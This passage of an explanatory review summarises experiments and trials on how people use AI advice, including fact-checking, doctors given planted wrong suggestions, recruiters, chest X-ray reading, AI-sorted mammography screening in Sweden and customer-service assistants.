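The advice was right equally often whether or not the verdicts agreed, but participants treated agreement as confirmation. Both verdicts came from the same model, so they could easily share a mistake. The breakdown raised accuracy only because the advice was usually right and participants rejected too much of it. They overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all decisions and wrong advice in 9.7%, so overriding caused about twice as many errors as it corrected.

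In a deployed system, conflict between sources may well predict errors, and people who got feedback might learn to treat it as a warning. Participants in this experiment had no chance to learn this. Designers could avoid the false reassurance by showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict, but Mishra and colleagues have not tested whether people would then correct more mistakes.

### Several AI advisers at once

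A panel of separate AI advisers might be even more persuasive than two matching verdicts from one model. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave 260 workers on a Japanese crowdsourcing platform one, three or five AI advisers. Each worker predicted one of three things: whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet their partner again. They made a prediction, read the advisers' predictions and reasons one after another, and could then change their answer.

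Three advisers were better than one in two of the tasks. Average accuracy on incomes rose from 70.6% to 73.7%, and median accuracy on dating rose from 64% to 68%. The number of advisers made no significant difference on reoffending. Five advisers were not significantly better than one in any task.

The gains were smaller than they would have been if the advisers' errors had been independent and workers had always followed the majority. Each adviser was right exactly 70% of the time, so under those conditions workers would have been right 78.4% of the time with three advisers and 83.7% with five. But the advisers were small statistical models (decision trees) trained on the same data, with GPT-4o writing out their reasons, so their errors overlapped. Workers also didn't simply go with the majority.

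Workers were much more likely to follow a unanimous panel than a divided one, whether the majority was right or wrong. In the income task with three advisers, workers who started with a wrong answer switched to the right one 90% of the time when all three advisers gave it, but only 46% of the time when one dissented. Workers who started with the right answer kept it only 21% of the time when all three advisers disagreed with them, but 60% of the time when one agreed. When five advisers split three to two, seeing their advice did not make workers significantly more accurate than they had been in their first answers.

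Unlike agreement in the used-car experiment, unanimity here predicted accuracy, so following a unanimous panel was usually sensible. People seem to respond to agreement in much the same way whether or not it predicts accuracy, so a designer who shows several opinions should first check that it does. Tsuchiya and Baba also gave another 88 workers panels with human faces, names and a conversational tone, but these features had no significant effect on accuracy. Panels of language models might be more persuasive than these simple advisers because they could give long arguments and answer questions.

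### Keeping the person's judgment separate from the AI's

People who make a first judgment tend to stick to it, even when the AI correctly disagrees. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a *hybrid confirmation tree*, which doesn't require anyone to change their mind. A person and an AI judge the case separately. If they agree, their answer stands; if not, a second person, who also hasn't seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie. The result is the same as a majority vote among two people and an AI, but the second person judges only the disputed cases. At least one person always supports the final answer.

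Let p be the accuracy of each person and q the accuracy of the AI, and suppose that their errors are independent. The tree is right with probability

pq + p(1 − q)p + (1 − p)qp

The terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where only the person is right and the tiebreaker agrees, and where only the AI is right and the tiebreaker agrees. For an advised person who sticks with their answer whenever the AI agrees, the corresponding formula is

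pq + p(1 − q)r + (1 − p)qh

where r is the share of wrong contrary advice that the person rejects and h is the share of right contrary advice that the person adopts. Berger and colleagues estimated r at 80% and h at only 34%. With p = 75% and q = 80%, the tree is right 86.3% of the time and the advised person 78.8%.

Real errors are not independent, so the actual advantage was smaller. The researchers tested the tree on 10 existing datasets with almost 42,000 decisions on skin cancer, fake videos, reoffending and other subjects. They formed every possible pair of answers that people had given without AI, combined each pair with the AI's answer, and compared the results with the answers of people who had received AI advice. The tree was more accurate in all 10 datasets, by 4.45 percentage points on average. When the AI was right and the first person wrong, the tiebreaker sided with the AI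 71% of the time, about twice as often as advised people adopted such advice. The tree did worse than advised people when the AI was wrong, but the AI was right 77% of the time.

This was a simulation with recorded answers, so it does not show that the procedure would work as well in a workplace. It also compares two people with one. The tree needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, and an employer could use that labour differently, for example by giving the first person more time. The extra labour is easier to justify if the tiebreaker is a scarce senior expert, who then sees only the disputed cases.

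A much stronger AI would also change the result. If people are right 75% of the time and the AI 95%, the formula gives the tree an accuracy of 91.9%. That is still far more accurate than an advised person as stubborn as those in these datasets, but less accurate than the AI alone, because two mistaken people can outvote it.

### Advice and the willingness to say "I don't know"

In most of these experiments, participants had to give an answer. At work, people often have the important option of not answering yet. For example, a loan officer can ask for more documents, and a customer service agent can pass a question to a specialist. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested how access to AI affects whether people use this option. In five experiments with 3,132 participants, they asked six questions about visual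 details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, would nearly always get wrong.

In the first experiment, participants without AI declined 36% of the questions, and those who could consult it declined 6%. In a repeat with pre-recorded AI answers, the figures were 44% and 3%. The effect was just as large when the advice appeared automatically. Across the experiments, when no money was at stake, participants answered 27.5% of the questions correctly without AI and only 9.2% with it. So besides leading people to answer questions they would otherwise have declined, the AI replaced answers they would have got right. In the one experiment that measured it, average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100.

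Marcoccia and colleagues then paid some participants 10 cents for each right answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one, with no gain or loss for declining. In the experiment that reminded participants of these payment rules at every question, those with AI asked for its advice less often (4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3) and gave more right answers (16% instead of 11%). But they still declined only 8% of the questions, while paid participants without AI declined 41%. By these figures, the average participant with AI lost about 36 cents over the six questions and the average participant without it lost about 3 cents.

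The experiments show that people will accept fluent wrong answers on subjects where they would otherwise have admitted ignorance, but not that they were unreasonable to do so. Nobody told the participants that the AI was bad at these questions, and anyone who had found AI reliable elsewhere had reason to expect a right answer. If the advice had usually been right, answering more questions would have been an improvement. The leading models the researchers tried, including GPT-5.5, often answered correctly, though all of them failed on the hardest question. A better model would therefore have led far fewer participants to wrong answers. The danger remains on the rare questions that even a good model gets wrong, because a person who has stopped considering "I don't know" has one less chance to catch the mistake.

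### Which cases to automate, and what to show on the rest

An employer can automate some cases, show the AI's assessment on others and withhold it on the rest. There are far too many such designs to test one by one. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) shows how to compare them using a single curve.

In their fact-checking experiment, the AI gives a calibrated probability x that each statement is true. V(x) is the probability that a person judges the statement correctly after seeing x. The method assumes that a person's accuracy depends only on x, not on how the system words it or how the probability was produced. For example, people must do equally well with a plain 70% and with a 70% that the designer made by pooling cases at 50% and 90%. If this assumption holds, one experiment in which people see every assessment is enough to estimate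 V and predict how other designs would perform.

The shape of V determines how much of the AI's assessment to show. If V is convex (curved upwards like a bowl), people do best when they see the exact assessment. For example, suppose the AI puts 42 statements at 24% and 58 at 81%. According to the estimated curve, people who see these assessments are right on 73% of the first group and 79% of the second, or about 76 of the 100 statements. If the designer instead reports the average, 57%, for every statement, people are right on only 64. On a convex curve, the average of V at two points is never below V at the average point, so pooling cases can't improve accuracy.

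The theory of effort crowd-out allows V to be non-convex. If people stopped checking whenever the AI's advice was confident, their accuracy at the confident ends of the curve could fall so much that vaguer advice would be better. Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI reported certainty than when it reported 50%, but the estimated curve was still approximately convex because the loss of checking was too small to cancel the benefit of better information.

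The height of V determines what to automate. The AI alone is right with probability max{x, 1 − x}: if it puts a statement at 90% or at 10%, it has a 90% chance of being right. Wherever

V(x) < max{x, 1 − x}

people who see the assessment do worse than they would by simply following it, so an employer who cares only about accuracy should automate those cases. An ideal reasoner would never fall below this line. The participants fell below it whenever x was under 0.33 or over 0.69. In between, they added something. When the AI was at 50%, and so no better than a coin toss, they were right 62% of the time.

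Agarwal and colleagues estimated the curve in July 2024 with 1,501 online participants, who each judged 30 statements from a database built on Wikipedia. Participants could search the web and earned 35 cents for each correct answer. The AI was GPT-4o without internet access, which was right 73.3% of the time on its own. In September 2024 the researchers used the curve to design five policies and tested all five on 2,000 new participants.

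| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Automate confident cases; people see the AI's assessment on the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| Automate confident cases; people decide the rest without it | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide everything and see the exact assessment | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three levels, like a traffic light | 73.2% | 72.5% |
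| People decide everything without the AI's assessment | 67.3% | 68.9% |

Every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the result. The largest error was for people without AI, who did better than the curve predicted, probably because the statements the AI was confident about were also slightly easier for people. The key assumption is therefore not exactly true, but the error did not change which policies were best.

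When people had to decide every case, advice clearly improved their accuracy, by 3.5 points, but they still did slightly worse than GPT-4o alone. The two policies that automated the cases where the AI was confident were more accurate than either people or AI alone. Under those policies, advice added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance, so the complementarity came from dividing the cases rather than from the advice. Automating also reduced the average time that people spent per statement from about 45 seconds to 20. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that even a statistical rule with access to both the AI's assessment and the person's would have reached only 75.3%, so better advice or a better way of combining the two assessments could have gained very little on this task.

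People seem to have failed to follow confident advice more because they trusted themselves too much than because they trusted the AI too little. Of the statements that participants called certainly false, 29% were true, and of those they called certainly true, 16% were false. Agarwal and colleagues estimated how participants combined the AI's assessment with their own evidence, then estimated the effect of correcting each bias separately. Removing the overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while giving the AI's assessment its proper weight would have raised it by 0.1 points.

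Since V describes people and not the AI, the researchers could also estimate what a newer model would change. They took a sample of 5,000 statements and replaced GPT-4o's assessments with those of GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, with web access:

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything and see the assessment | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Best policy with automation | 75.7% | 86.7% |
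| Share of cases left to people under the best policy | 45.5% | 13.9% |

The best policy gained 2.3 points over the AI alone with GPT-4o, but it gains only about 0.4 with Sol. The gain is smaller because, although people still decide one case in seven, they are barely better than the model on most of those cases. Letting people decide everything now lowers accuracy by more than three points, even though the AI's advice is much better than before. Sol's true accuracy is probably higher than the table suggests. The researchers checked 20 of its supposed errors and found that 12 involved a wrong or ambiguous label in the database.

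These figures for Sol are predictions, and they assume that people would respond to an 80% from Sol exactly as they responded to an 80% from GPT-4o. Participants saw only a number, but someone who could read Sol's reasoning and open its sources might trust it more, or catch more of its mistakes.

### Paid participants and professionals

Most people in these experiments were new to the task, and the median participant spent 17 minutes on the used-car study and 44 minutes on the first fact-checking study. A session of 30 or 50 cases can't show how people treat advice after long use. For example, a loan officer who has used the same software for three years may have learned which of its recommendations to distrust, or may have stopped reading them.

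Experimenters also need plenty of wrong advice, so they often use an AI that is wrong in at least a quarter of cases. At work, wrong advice may be so rare that people stop expecting it. Because researchers need cases with known answers, they usually give participants a fixed file, which excludes soft information. A bonus of a few cents is also a poor substitute for a manager or a regulator who may ask why an employee ignored the software.

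Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between types of participant, but their sample mixed so many tasks that it could easily hide one. Agarwal and colleagues compared their online participants with the professional radiologists in an earlier study, and found that the radiologists made a different mistake, not the same one less often. They describe a person's final odds as the odds from the person's own evidence raised to one power, multiplied by the odds from the AI raised to another. If the two sources are independent, both powers should be 1. The online participants had powers of 1.6 for their own evidence and 0.8 for the AI's odds, compared with 0.87 and 0.26 for the radiologists.

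Suppose a person's own evidence favours "yes" 3 to 1, the AI's favours "no" 4 to 1, and there is no other information. The correct probability of "yes" is 43%. The online participants' powers give 66% and the radiologists' give 64%, so both groups would wrongly answer "yes". The online participants would do so mainly because they overrate their own evidence, and the radiologists because they largely disregard the AI. Showing people how often they are wrong might correct the online participants' mistake, but it would do little for the radiologists, who already judged their own evidence about right.

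## Trials with doctors and recruiters

On prepared cases, doctors and recruiters have made many of the same errors as laboratory participants, even though professionals should be harder to mislead because they know the work and have more to lose from a mistake. The best result so far comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where the AI mainly decided how many radiologists should look at each case.

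### Doctors who received wrong suggestions

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate the models' output. They could consult diagnostic suggestions from GPT-4o alongside their usual reference sources. Half the doctors got unaltered suggestions. For the other half, the researchers deliberately inserted errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases. According to NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors, about 70% of the doctors in each group consulted the suggestions.

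Three doctors scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from. The participating doctors averaged 84.9% with the unaltered suggestions and 73.3% with the flawed set. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with the unaltered suggestions and 76.1% with the flawed set.

Training therefore did not make these doctors immune to bad advice. But the trial can't show whether they would have done better without AI, because both groups had it. In the three altered cases, the doctors received a wrong suggestion instead of a right one, which would make even an ideal reasoner do worse.

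The same group, Qazi, Ali and colleagues, then tested a warning in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026). They gave 72 trained doctors six cases with suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1, and again made three of the suggestions wrong. One group of doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a rating of each suggestion, shown as a number and a traffic-light colour. The researchers averaged these ratings from three language models of different families. Doctors who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

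This remedy is inexpensive but may work less well outside the trial. The researchers inserted the errors on purpose, so other models had a good chance of spotting them. When a model makes an error on its own, the case is often hard, and the other models may make the same mistake, so the traffic light would show green. The trial also tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it is unclear which helped.

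### Planted errors and ordinary practice

Half the suggestions in the flawed sets were wrong, which is far more than a hospital would tolerate. Suppose that in the first trial the doctors with the flawed set did as well as the others on the three unaltered cases, with 90.5% of first-choice diagnoses right. To average 76.1%, they must have been right on about 62% of the altered cases. If only one suggestion in 20 had been wrong, the same doctors would have averaged

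0.95 × 90.5% + 0.05 × 62% ≈ 89%,

a loss of less than two points instead of 14.

Planted errors can show how often people catch a given mistake, but not how often an AI makes such mistakes. They may also misrepresent how alert people are at work. Someone who meets three bad suggestions in 75 minutes has reason to become suspicious, while a doctor who meets one a month may have stopped checking for them. On the other hand, written cases leave out the colleagues and later tests that may catch a hospital doctor's error before it does harm.

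Hospital records include errors the AI made in real use, but often nobody can say for certain which of its results were wrong. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) examines 117,063 scans that 389 radiologists read for blood clots in the lungs. The hospital system introduced an AI tool at its eight sites between 2019 and 2022. The tool classifies each scan as showing a clot or not, and moves scans with a suspected clot to the top of the queue.

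Radiologists rejected 30% of the clots that the AI flagged in the first year and 12% in the second. They may have learned that the flags were usually right, stopped checking them properly, or come to fear blame for dismissing a flag that proved correct. Researchers have examined this fear of blame as a possible influence using mock juries. Patients' death rates were roughly the same before and after the tool's introduction. A large harm is therefore unlikely, but a modest number of wrong diagnoses would not show up in death rates.

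Even after five years, some radiologists rejected half the clots the AI flagged, while others accepted nearly all of them. Unless their patients were very different, they can't all have been using the tool well. Some patients had a second scan within 30 days of a radiologist diagnosing a clot that the AI had not found. On 54% of those second scans, neither the radiologist nor the AI found a clot. The first diagnosis may have been wrong, or treatment may have dissolved the clot, so the second scans don't show whether the radiologist or the AI was right.

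### Recruiters with a better or a worse AI

Doctors in the planted-error trials did not know how reliable the suggestions they received were. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua told recruiters exactly how accurate their AI was and measured how hard they then worked. He hired 181 professional recruiters at their usual hourly rates, $40 on average, with a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each judged 44 résumés for a software job and chose whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. He built the résumés from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so he knew which choices were correct.

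One group worked without AI. The others had an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or always. Software engineers wrote the two imperfect programs for a study published in 2020, well before the language models that recruiters could use now. Recruiters first assessed four résumés alone and eight with the AI, and learned after each one whether they had been right. The remaining 32 résumés counted. Dell'Acqua measured effort by the seconds a recruiter spent on each résumé and the number of clicks, since each click revealed another part of the application.

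| AI's accuracy | Recruiters' accuracy | Seconds per résumé |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72.3% | 20 |
| 75% | 75.4% | 30 |
| 85% | 74.4% | 19 |
| 100% | 84.8% | 19 |

(The figures for the groups with AI are estimates that adjust for recruiters' characteristics.)

Recruiters given an AI that was 85% accurate did slightly worse than those given one that was 75% accurate. Dell'Acqua attributes this to effort crowd-out, meaning that recruiters with the better AI had less reason to check it.

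The evidence for this is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The difference of one percentage point between the two groups could easily be chance (p = 0.52). It is clearer, at about p = 0.05, only on a ten-point scale that also rewards confidence in right answers and penalises confidence in wrong ones. The groups did not differ significantly in clicks but differed greatly in time spent on each résumé. However, recruiters with the 85% AI spent about as long as recruiters with no AI. The difference in time therefore looks more like extra care from recruiters with the weaker AI, which they knew to be wrong a quarter of the time, than inattention from those with the better one.

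The recruiters' larger mistake was to override good advice. Those with the 85% AI would have been right 85% of the time if they had always followed it, about ten points more often than they were. Those with the perfect AI knew from their instructions that it was right in more than 99% of cases, but they still overrode about 15% of its recommendations, and every override was an error. The paper concludes that an employer may want a lower-quality AI. That could make sense if a recruiter must have the final say, but an employer who cared only about accuracy on this task should have let the 85% AI decide.

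The perfect AI raised accuracy by 16.8 percentage points among recruiters who reported less experience in the field, but by only 10.9 points among those who reported more. The more experienced recruiters gained more from the 75% AI. They appear to have trusted their own judgment more whichever AI they had, which helped when the AI was weak but limited their gains when it was strong.

### Radiologists who misused good predictions

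*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026; first released as a working paper in 2023) shows in more detail how experts can fail to benefit from accurate predictions. In the experiment, 227 professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays from past patients. They saw some X-rays alone, some with an AI's probabilities, some with the patient's clinical history, and some with both. Most of the conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers treated the average judgment of five experienced chest specialists as the correct answer.

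The AI was a 2019 image classifier that used only the X-ray, but it was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved their assessments 18% closer to the AI's, but did not make them more accurate on average. Seeing the patient's clinical history reduced their error by 4%.

The average effect was zero because gains and losses cancelled out. The AI's predictions helped when they gave a condition a very low probability, and did harm when they were uncertain. Suppose a radiologist is nearly certain that a lung is clear, then sees that the AI puts the chance of disease at 40%. That figure is based on an image the radiologist has already examined, so it should count for little. A radiologist who treats it as new evidence becomes less certain of a correct reading.

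Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists gave the AI's reading too little weight and treated it as independent of their own. The second error, called correlation neglect, made the advice harmful. Underweighting alone could not have done so, because someone who moves too little in the right direction still gains.

The researchers offered some participants a chance of a $120 bonus for accuracy, but this made no significant difference to the results. They calculated that the best way to use these radiologists and this AI was to send most cases either to a radiologist without AI or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who could see the AI's prediction. Training radiologists to combine the prediction properly with their own judgment would change that result, but the participants had already seen 50 worked examples of the AI's output before they began.

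### How AI sorted mammograms in Sweden

Two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram in Sweden, although the great majority of women screened have no cancer. A trial there randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to this standard double reading or to a procedure in which AI determined how many people read each examination. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe the procedure:

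1. A program called Transpara gives each examination a cancer risk score from 1 to 10. About a tenth of all examinations receive each score.
2. Examinations with scores of 1 to 9 go to one radiologist. Those with a score of 10 go to two, and the second can see what the first concluded.
3. The radiologist knows the score but first reads the images without any marks on them. If the score is 8 or more, the radiologist then switches on marks that highlight suspicious areas.
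4. The radiologist clears the woman, recalls her for more tests, or refers a difficult case to a meeting where two radiologists decide together. In the 1% of examinations with the highest risk, the instruction is to recall the woman unless the finding is an obvious false alarm.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the workload and the cancers that screening found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added data on *interval cancers*, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and either before the next screening or within two years.

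| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists using AI did 44% less reading and found 76 more cancers than those working without it, with almost the same rate of false alarms. This is much stronger evidence than experiments with written cases can offer, because the patients were real and the researchers followed them to see who became ill.

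The result for interval cancers is less certain. They were 12% less common with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more (p = 0.41). The researchers designed the trial to rule out an increase of more than 20%, which it did. It did not establish a decrease, although ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reported one without mentioning the uncertainty.

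Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but only 11 fewer were found in that group afterwards, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have come to light within two years. Some might never have caused harm, in which case finding them led to needless treatment. Hernström and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that most were harmless, since 53 of the 76 were invasive and the AI group did not have more of the lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts. Later screening rounds should show whether the procedure found dangerous cancers earlier.

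In the Swedish procedure, the score mainly determines how much human attention an examination gets, whereas the loan officer in the earlier examples has to decide whether to believe a recommendation on every application. If the program wrongly gives a cancer a low score, the woman loses the second reading but still has the first. Selective automation would remove both readings. The radiologist also sees the AI's marks only after looking at the images unaided, and so has already formed a view of them.

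But the procedure does include advice. A radiologist who sees a score of 2 before opening the images may look less carefully, and the instruction to recall the highest-risk women is close to a decision by the AI. The trial tested the whole procedure, so it can't separate the effect of sorting from the effects of the marks or the recall rule. It also had no group in which the AI decided alone. The 16 radiologists were mostly very experienced and worked at one site with one AI system.

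Results from Denmark suggest that a similar procedure works in routine use. Since November 2021, an AI system in the Capital Region has decided whether each mammogram goes to one reader or two. About 70% of examinations went to a single reader, reading work fell by a third, and cancer detection improved, according to the Radiological Society of North America's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload*. The study compared women screened before and after the change, so other changes over time could have contributed. Several Swedish regions have also begun to adopt AI-supported screening, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

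### Doctors with AI against AI alone

Language models make it easier to compare a doctor advised by AI with the AI alone, since both can answer the same written case. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports an early trial of this kind. Access to a language model did not significantly improve doctors' scores, although the model alone scored much higher than they did, with a median of 92% against 74% for doctors with conventional resources.

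Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) suspected that the way doctors and AI worked together was at fault. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial of clinician-AI collaborative workflows*, they used the same cases and scoring with 70 US doctors and a version of GPT-4 instructed to act as a colleague. The doctor and the model each analysed the case, and the model then set out where they agreed and disagreed and criticised each diagnosis. Doctors scored 75% with only conventional resources, 82% when they used the AI as a second opinion, and 85% when they saw its analysis first. The model alone scored 87%, which was not significantly different from the scores of doctors who worked with it.

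These results show clear augmentation but no sign of complementarity. In the second-opinion group, doctors' scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after they consulted the AI. Unexpectedly, the doctor's answer influenced the model when the doctor went first. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list, which was meant to be independent, contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor had gone first and 3% of the time when the model had. A doctor who wants an independent second opinion would therefore do better to leave their own diagnoses out of the prompt.

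Newer models have widened the gap between AI and unaided doctors. An essay in the medical journal JAMA in August 2026 argued that AI alone may soon give better care than doctors who use AI, at least for some tasks, and that doctors who check its work may make it worse. *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) describes the evidence for this argument. OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex real cases, while 20 internal medicine doctors did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that doctors with AI did no better than AI alone.

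Most of this evidence comes from simulations, and some of the comparisons put the doctors at a disadvantage, such as one in which they had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. With a written case, the AI also doesn't have to get the facts from a patient. Google's AMIE system did well at that in simulated consultations, though. Doctors rated its history-taking favourably in 85% of them, compared with 50% for human doctors. Medical Economics notes that a few recent studies found doctors equal to or better than AI, and that two of the essay's four authors have financial interests in medical AI. The argument is strongest for diagnosis from a complete written record. The Swedish trial didn't test the AI alone, so it can't confirm or refute the argument for mammograms.

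### Loss of skill

Doctors who rely on AI for long enough may become worse at the work it does for them. The JAMA essay gives this as one reason supervision by doctors could become less useful. Medical Economics reports that researchers have already documented such a decline among endoscopists, who examine the bowel with a camera, after exposure to AI-assisted colonoscopy.

Most of the other trials could not have detected a loss of skill. An hour with a chatbot is too short, and researchers can only detect a loss by testing people again without the AI. The Swedish radiologists worked with AI for much longer, but they rolled a die before each session to decide whether to use it. They read unaided in about half their sessions, which may have kept them in practice. Radiologists at a clinic that uses AI for every mammogram would not get that practice.

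Nearly all of those radiologists had also learned to read mammograms before the trial began, and only those with more than two years' experience could read an examination alone. Doctors who train with AI from the start may never learn to read mammograms as well without it. If so, the single reader who checks each low-risk mammogram would be less likely to notice a cancer the program missed.

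## Field experiments in customer service

Companies that serve customers by chat can give an AI assistant to some employees and not others, then compare the two groups' results over weeks or months of ordinary work. These experiments include thousands of employees, but the companies rarely know the correct answer to each query. They record how long the chat took, how the customer rated it and whether the customer came back. An assistant can improve one of these measures without improving the others.

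### One assisted chat

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that suggests replies to customer service agents at Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace in China. Suppose a customer writes that a replacement jacket has not arrived. A simple chatbot answers first, and if it can't help, the customer reaches a human agent. The agent then sees two lines of text that the customer can't see. One is a diagnosis (the customer is asking about an exchange) and the other is a proposed solution (offer to speed it up). The agent can send a suggestion with one click, copy and edit it, or ignore it and write a reply.

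The agent still has to judge whether the diagnosis is right, which may mean checking the order history or asking for a photograph. The agent also handles the rest of the case, such as contacting the seller, because the assistant helps mainly at the start of the chat. Alibaba's standard procedures limit which remedies an agent may offer, with or without AI.

Assistants of this kind learn from past conversations. Alibaba further trained its own Qwen language models on service chats, order details and customer information. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied an American tool built on OpenAI's GPT models. The tool's developers trained it on chats labelled with outcomes, such as whether the agent had solved the problem and how long it took, and marked which chats came from top agents. They also trained it to favour empathetic and professional replies. The tool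 therefore learned what good agents say in chats that end quickly and well. Such replies are often right, but the developers labelled how each chat ended, not whether each reply was correct.

### A gain in speed, mostly for beginners

A 2025 journal article by Brynjolfsson and colleagues covers 5,172 agents, most of them in the Philippines, who gave technical support to small American businesses for a large software company. The company introduced the AI tool mainly between autumn 2020 and early 2021, well before ChatGPT. Because the company had few licences and trainers, members of the same team gained access at different times. In total, 1,636 agents had access at some point in the study. The researchers compared the change in agents' results when they gained access with the change over the same months among agents without it.

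Access to the AI tool raised the number of problems an agent resolved per hour by 15%, from about 2.0 to 2.3. Agents finished each chat 8.5% faster and handled more chats at once. The share of chats they resolved rose by 1.3 percentage points from 82%, an increase that could be due to chance, and customer satisfaction did not measurably change.

Managers decided who got access first, and they might have picked agents who were about to improve anyway. A small pilot that assigned access randomly provides some evidence against this, because its 22 agents with access improved by about as much as agents in the main study. However, the researchers could not identify the pilot's control group, so they had to compare these agents with all their colleagues.

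With the tool, the least skilled fifth of agents resolved 36% more problems per hour. New agents with the tool performed as well after two months as agents without it did after more than six. The most skilled fifth resolved no more problems per hour than before, and their resolution rates and customer satisfaction fell slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the tool may have distracted these agents, or led them to send adequate suggestions instead of writing better replies.

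The best agents gained little, as the theory of overlapping information predicts, since the tool had learned largely from people like them. The tool also saved more time on unfamiliar problems, shortening chats by about 15% on the topics an agent had met least often and by 10% on the topics the agent knew best.

On average, agents followed 38% of the suggestions. They did not necessarily override the other 62%, because they may have given the same solutions in their own words. Agents who followed the most suggestions in their first month became about 25% more productive, while those who followed the fewest became about 10% more productive. Following the suggestions may have caused the difference, or agents may have followed the tool more because it helped them more. The best agents followed more suggestions over time even though the quality of their chats had slipped, which may be a sign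 of over-reliance.

### What agents could do when the tool failed

Agents seem to have learned from the tool's advice. The tool sometimes broke down for minutes or hours. During these outages, agents who had used it for just a month returned to roughly their old speed, as expected if they had only been copying its suggestions. But after three months, agents handled chats faster during an outage than they had before they ever had the tool, though only if they had followed its suggestions closely.

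This result is more hopeful than the loss of skill among endoscopists, but the evidence for it is weaker than for the main finding. Outages were rare and did not happen at random. Learning alone can't explain why the estimated time saving was larger during outages than when the tool was working, so the chats themselves probably differed. The researchers also knew only how long these chats took, not whether the agents solved the problem.

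The study covers one company with a fairly stable product. Where products or rules change quickly, a tool trained on old chats could spread outdated answers. The language model in the study is also several generations old. A 2026 model might provide information that even the best agents don't have, and could then help them too.

### Having access and using the advice

In an experiment from 23 January to 19 February 2024, Alibaba randomly gave 2,895 of 5,940 agents, all with less than a year in the job, access to the assistant. Agents with access used a suggestion in only 21.5% of their chats, usually without editing it. About 18% never used one, and 6% used one in every chat.

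The *effect of access* compares all the agents who had the assistant with all those who didn't. To find the *effect of use*, the researchers could not simply compare users with non-users, because agents with lower ratings used the assistant more. They divided the effect of access by the increase in use that access caused:

effect of use = effect of access / increase in the share of chats with a suggestion used

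For ratings, this is 0.042 / 0.228 = 0.184 points on a five-point scale. (The increase is 22.8% rather than 21.5% because the researchers averaged over agents' working days, not over chats.)

| | Effect of access | Effect of use |
|---|---|---|
| Time to identify the problem | −7.9% | −27.6% |
| Length of chat | −1.1% | −4.1% |
| Customer rating (1 to 5) | +0.042 | +0.184 |
| Share of ratings that were 1 or 2 | −1.2 points | −5.4 points |
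| Customers returning within three days | no change | no change |

The first column is the relevant one for a manager deciding whether to install the assistant. The second estimates the effect of an agent going from using no suggestions to using one in every chat. It does not predict the effect of requiring all agents to use suggestions, because the agents in the study chose when a suggestion was worth sending. The savings are small in absolute terms. Agents took about 36 seconds to identify a problem, so having access saved about three seconds and using suggestions saved about ten, in chats that lasted nearly eight minutes.

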